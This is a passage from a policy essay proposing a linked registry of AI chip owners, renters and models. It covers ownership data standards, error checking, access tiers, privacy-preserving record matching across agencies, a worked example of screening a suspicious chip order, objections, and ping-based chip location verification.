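The ownership filings also need a common layout, or staff will spend time converting them. The best-known candidate is the Beneficial Ownership Data Standard (BODS), which describes people, companies and the links between them in machine-readable form. BODS sets no ownership threshold. Each statement can record how much someone owns or controls, as Open Ownership explains, so officials could apply different thresholds to the same data.

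Only a handful of jurisdictions have ever published data using the Beneficial Ownership Data Standard. Nigeria collects its ownership data in line with the standard, and Britain has committed to publishing in it, according to Open Ownership's *A globally recognised data exchange standard*. Open Ownership has put off a full version 1 to concentrate on supporting version 0.4, as its *Pausing development of the Beneficial Ownership Data Standard* explains.

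In the group's interviews, the organisation that got the most from the format used it to record complete corporate structures. Most registrars don't yet need to do this, which would explain the low uptake. An AI registry would need to, so it could sensibly use version 0.4 for owners and write its own additions for chips, rentals and models.

### Keeping the entries right

Checking every filing before it takes effect would give cleaner data but delay every order. If staff checked filings only afterwards, some chips would have shipped before anyone found the problem. As a compromise, software could immediately test every filing for missing numbers and impossible ownership chains, and hold only large or unusual orders for staff to examine.

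People who use the data can also find errors, and the LEI system lets them challenge a record they think is wrong. GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report August 2026* (2026) counts 4,546 new challenges that month and 3,990 closed ones, which took five days to resolve on average. Of the closed challenges, 69 percent led to a change. At the same rate of challenges per record, a registry of 2,000 customers would receive about three a month, which a small office could handle. But far fewer people would see a confidential registry and spot its mistakes, so the law would have to require chip sellers, providers and banks to report any entry that conflicted with their own files.

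The twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues propose suit facts about a model, but a chip buyer could change owners and receive several deliveries in six months. Tying updates to events would be safer, so a seller could not ship until it had recorded the transfer and the buyer had confirmed its owners. A customer that changed owners during a rental could have a fixed deadline, perhaps seven days, to report the change. Short deadlines produce more late and careless filings, so the penalty for lateness should be much lighter than the penalty for lying.

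The office should keep old entries on file. Open Ownership's *An open solution for interoperability* describes features in version 0.4 of BODS for recording how ownership changes over time. Each entry needs two dates, one for when the fact became true and one for when the office learned of it. Suppose Osier buys Fennel on 1 March and reports this on 7 March. A reseller that checked the registry and then shipped chips on 4 March acted in good faith. With only the first date on file, an investigator might conclude that the reseller had ignored the new owner. The disadvantage of keeping old entries is that the office holds more personal data for longer, so the law should also set deadlines for deleting them.

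Suspending a rental is harsher than holding a delivery because it interrupts work in progress. The office might therefore begin by holding new deliveries, and set itself a deadline for deciding. It could then punish deliberate falsehoods with fines tied to turnover, which McKernon and colleagues favour.

Finally, the government has to decide who can read the registry. The taskforce recommends layers of access, with full details for the authorities and less for everyone else. For compute, the layers might look like this:

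| User | What the user could see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Registry staff and export officials | Full files, including home addresses and rentals | Leaks, and searches without good reason |
| Other agencies and foreign partners | Owners of a company they name | Use for some unrelated purpose |
| Chip sellers and compute providers | "Proceed", "wait" or "contact the office", for their own customers only | A buyer could place test orders to learn what triggers an alert |
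| The public | Names of registered developers, and national totals | Too little detail for outsiders to find errors |

Giving sellers and providers only a short answer would also keep them from learning about their rivals' customers, which might otherwise break competition law.

### Matching lists without exchanging them

Agencies often cannot pool their files even when they want to. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) says that complex financial crimes are hard to detect because the evidence is scattered across organisations and privacy constraints limit large-scale data matching. An American and a Japanese agency that each held a list of compute customers would face the same problem. Several techniques would let them find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest.

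The simplest way to match records without revealing them uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but anyone who receives hashed company numbers can hash all five million numbers in a national register and look for matching strings. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. Two agencies that share the key can send their hashes to a third body that doesn't have it, and that body reports only the matches. The agencies could still guess the numbers if they got hold of each other's hashes, so they have to trust the third body not to pass them on.

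Private set intersection does without the third body. In one common version, each agency picks a secret number, *a* for the first and *b* for the second, and they proceed as follows:

1. The first agency converts each company number *x* into a large number H(*x*), raises it to the power *a*, and sends the results to the second. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime, which makes it impractical to work out the secret power.
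2. The second agency raises those results to the power *b* and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own companies' numbers, raised to the power *b*.
3. The first agency raises the second agency's numbers to the power *a* and looks for values that appear in both sets.

(H(*x*)^a)^b = (H(*x*)^b)^a

A company on both lists therefore ends up with the same final value whichever agency started with it. The first agency learns which of its companies are on the other list, and the second learns only how long the first list is. Services already use private set intersection to find which of a person's contacts have joined and to check passwords against stolen ones, according to *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

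Both techniques need exact matches. "Quillon" and "Quilon" give completely different hashes, so a single missing letter hides the match. This is a serious problem for names, but not for correctly copied company numbers.

One remedy is to compare pieces of names. "Quillon" contains six pairs of neighbouring letters (qu, ui, il, ll, lo, on), and "Quilon" contains five, all of which are also in "Quillon". A standard measure of similarity doubles the number of shared pairs and divides by the total:

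2 × 5 ÷ (6 + 5) = 0.91

Each agency hides the letters of each name in a Bloom filter, which starts as a long row of zeros. It runs every pair of adjacent letters through several hash functions, and each result gives a position in the row to set to one. Similar names have ones in many of the same places, as *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) explains.

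*Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (2014) cites a study of 26 million hospital admissions in which Bloom filter encoding caused no loss in matching quality, but it also demonstrates an attack on this kind of encoding. Common letter pairs leave recognisable patterns, and an attacker who knows which names are frequent can use these patterns to recover the original names. Organisations around the world now use Bloom filters to link records, but *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) warns that the filters remain open to such attacks.

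Stronger encryption is slower. *Privacy-preserving Fuzzy Name Matching for Sharing Financial Intelligence* (Kasyap, Atmaca and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets one bank search another's customers while the names stay encrypted. Only the searching bank learns whether there may be a match. Searching for 1,000 names among 100,000 took about 1,000 seconds, so a registry could check 2,000 customers in roughly half an hour. To save time, the method groups similar names and searches only the closest group, so it misses a few true matches. It also assumes that both banks follow the procedure and enter their data honestly. A method for approximate matching by Hao and colleagues is up to 145 times faster than an earlier one, but it compares numerical data, such as locations or fingerprint measurements, and not names directly.

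Governments already run similar systems. FCInet connects tax and financial-crime agencies in different countries without a central database. One agency turns chosen records into a coded filter and sends it to a partner. The partner's computer compares the filter with local files and reveals only the records that both agencies hold. Europe's financial intelligence units cross-match their data through FIU.net, which the EU upgraded in February 2025 (IFC Review's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025)).

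None of these methods would connect "Z.AI" with "Knowledge Atlas", but the simpler exact methods would if both agencies recorded company numbers.

### One order through the finished system

Suppose a linked registry exists, and Fennel orders 4,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a new data centre in Japan. Osier is in Dublin, and a lawyer holds its shares for Vera Lind, who lives in China.

The reseller enters Fennel's company number, its LEI and the site number. The software confirms that all three are current. This check could fail if the reseller picked the wrong Fennel company, or if Fennel ordered through a new company with a clean record.

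Next, the software follows the ownership links from Fennel to Osier and from Osier to the lawyer, who has registered as the beneficial owner and proved his identity. The check has failed to find the real owner, because the lawyer is only a nominee. But his personal number also appears on the files of 40 unrelated companies, which triggers an alert that a nominee with only one client would not have triggered.

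The software then compares the order with the site's registered power supply. In eight-chip servers, 4,000 B200s draw about 7 megawatts, but the data centre has registered only 3. This triggers a second alert, which doesn't depend on the lawyer. Fennel could have avoided this alert by overstating the site's power supply, unless someone checked the figure with the electricity company.

An official now holds the delivery for five working days and asks Fennel for its electricity contract and bank records showing who paid for Osier's shares. The payment came from Lind. This step depends on an official with enough time and suspicion to ask. An official who had already dismissed 20 false alerts that morning might accept the lawyer's word, and a careful forger might supply convincing bank records.

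The official corrects Osier's entry and asks BIS whether Lind's role means the sale needs a licence. BIS decides that it doesn't. The official releases 1,600 chips, about as many as the site can power, and holds the rest until Fennel shows where they will go. A different official might have released all 4,000, or refused the whole order without legal grounds and lost in court.

The data centre reports that the chips have arrived and gives their serial numbers, which match the reseller's list. But Fennel owns the data centre, whose staff could have copied the numbers from the delivery papers while the chips went somewhere else.

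### Objections and replies

The main purpose of a linked registry is to identify less familiar buyers and the owners behind them. A sceptic might say that a registry is unnecessary because everyone knows who the frontier developers are. This is a good argument against a registry of developers alone, which would fit on one page, but a much weaker one against a linked registry. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, and mapped the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer. A list of the leading AI laboratories would not have helped with any of this.

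Spies would certainly want a database of who owns AI chips, where they are and who rents them. The taskforce on ownership data warns that weak security at any one register could undermine trust in the whole network. One response is to leave each register's data where it is and share only the answers to queries. Of the five arrangements the taskforce considered, only one puts every country's data into a single international register. The others include a shared search page and direct exchanges between agencies or registers. Spreading the data out limits what a thief can take in one attack, but it also gives the thief more systems to attack. Collecting less data is a more reliable protection. McKernon and colleagues want a registry to collect only what it needs, and an office tracing owners and chips does not need a model's design or training data.

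Smaller providers would pay a larger share of their revenue. If checking customers cost $300,000 a year, that would be 0.03 percent of revenue for a provider earning $1 billion, but 3 percent for one earning $10 million. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their proposal covers only providers that can support large-scale AI and customers whose projects cost at least tens of millions of dollars. This argument is less convincing at the export-control threshold, where 760 H100s cost about $19 million. However, the rule of November 2026 already requires those providers to trace their customers' parent companies. A registry could reduce the cost if providers could look up the parent company in an official record and were safe from penalties when they relied on that record in good faith.

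Customers might move to countries with looser checks. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on other countries joining, and that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments. Egan and Heim likewise think consistent international standards are essential in the long run. For now, US export controls still apply to American chips in foreign data centres, so moving abroad doesn't free a customer from every check. Those controls would matter less if other countries' chips became good enough to replace American ones.

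Several recent proposals would make registration international. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that countries could set up registries of chips and data centres in less than a year. That seems plausible for the forms and the database, but Britain's experience suggests reliable entries would take much longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines a global registry of the compute supply with customer checks and audits, as part of a system for halting dangerous training runs.

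That last purpose will worry people who fear that a government would misuse records of who computes what. Officials could use them to put pressure on a company they disliked, or pass a rival's plans to a favoured firm. There is a similar argument over the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks on exported chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chip companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Supporters of a registry can't give the same answer, because a registry is meant to give officials information. They could instead propose a law that limits the permitted uses, a log of every search, and outside auditors who read the log. These would make abuse easier to detect, but a later legislature could still change the permitted uses.

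### Checking where the chips are

A registry records where people say their chips are. The chips may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and each sale is a chance to divert them. In the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The interview is about *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The study compared ways to check a chip's location: physical, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and electronic methods. It found that only physical inspections and one electronic method, the ping, were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough.

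In a ping check, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Satellite positioning would be less reliable, because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out.

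CSET estimates that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Beijing, but not which of two data centres in the same city it is in. Pings also reveal little about chips that have not yet been installed, such as those in transit or in a warehouse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore suggests using pings first and sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. It warns that a company could stage a video or generate one with AI.

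IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". In all of the more than 10 million scenarios CSET simulated, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did.

Some critics doubt that tracking can work at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposed law doesn't match the way companies build, deploy and move chips. CSET thinks location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but calls their shortcomings significant. According to Transformer, Nvidia has resisted endorsing the Chip Security Act. But it has developed a tracking tool that covers 100,000 chips and plans location checks for specialist cloud companies outside the United States,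 though it has given no start date (Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)).

Location checks also need a registry. An official can't interpret a ping from Osaka without knowing where the chip is supposed to be. CSET therefore recommends that a single body know the intended location of every chip, even after several resales, and IAPS suggests pairing pings with a central chip registry. For Fennel's order, an official would expect 1,600 replies from near the Japanese site. If only 900 chips replied, the other 700 might be in boxes, switched off for repairs or in another country, and an inspector with the list of serial numbers would have to go and look.
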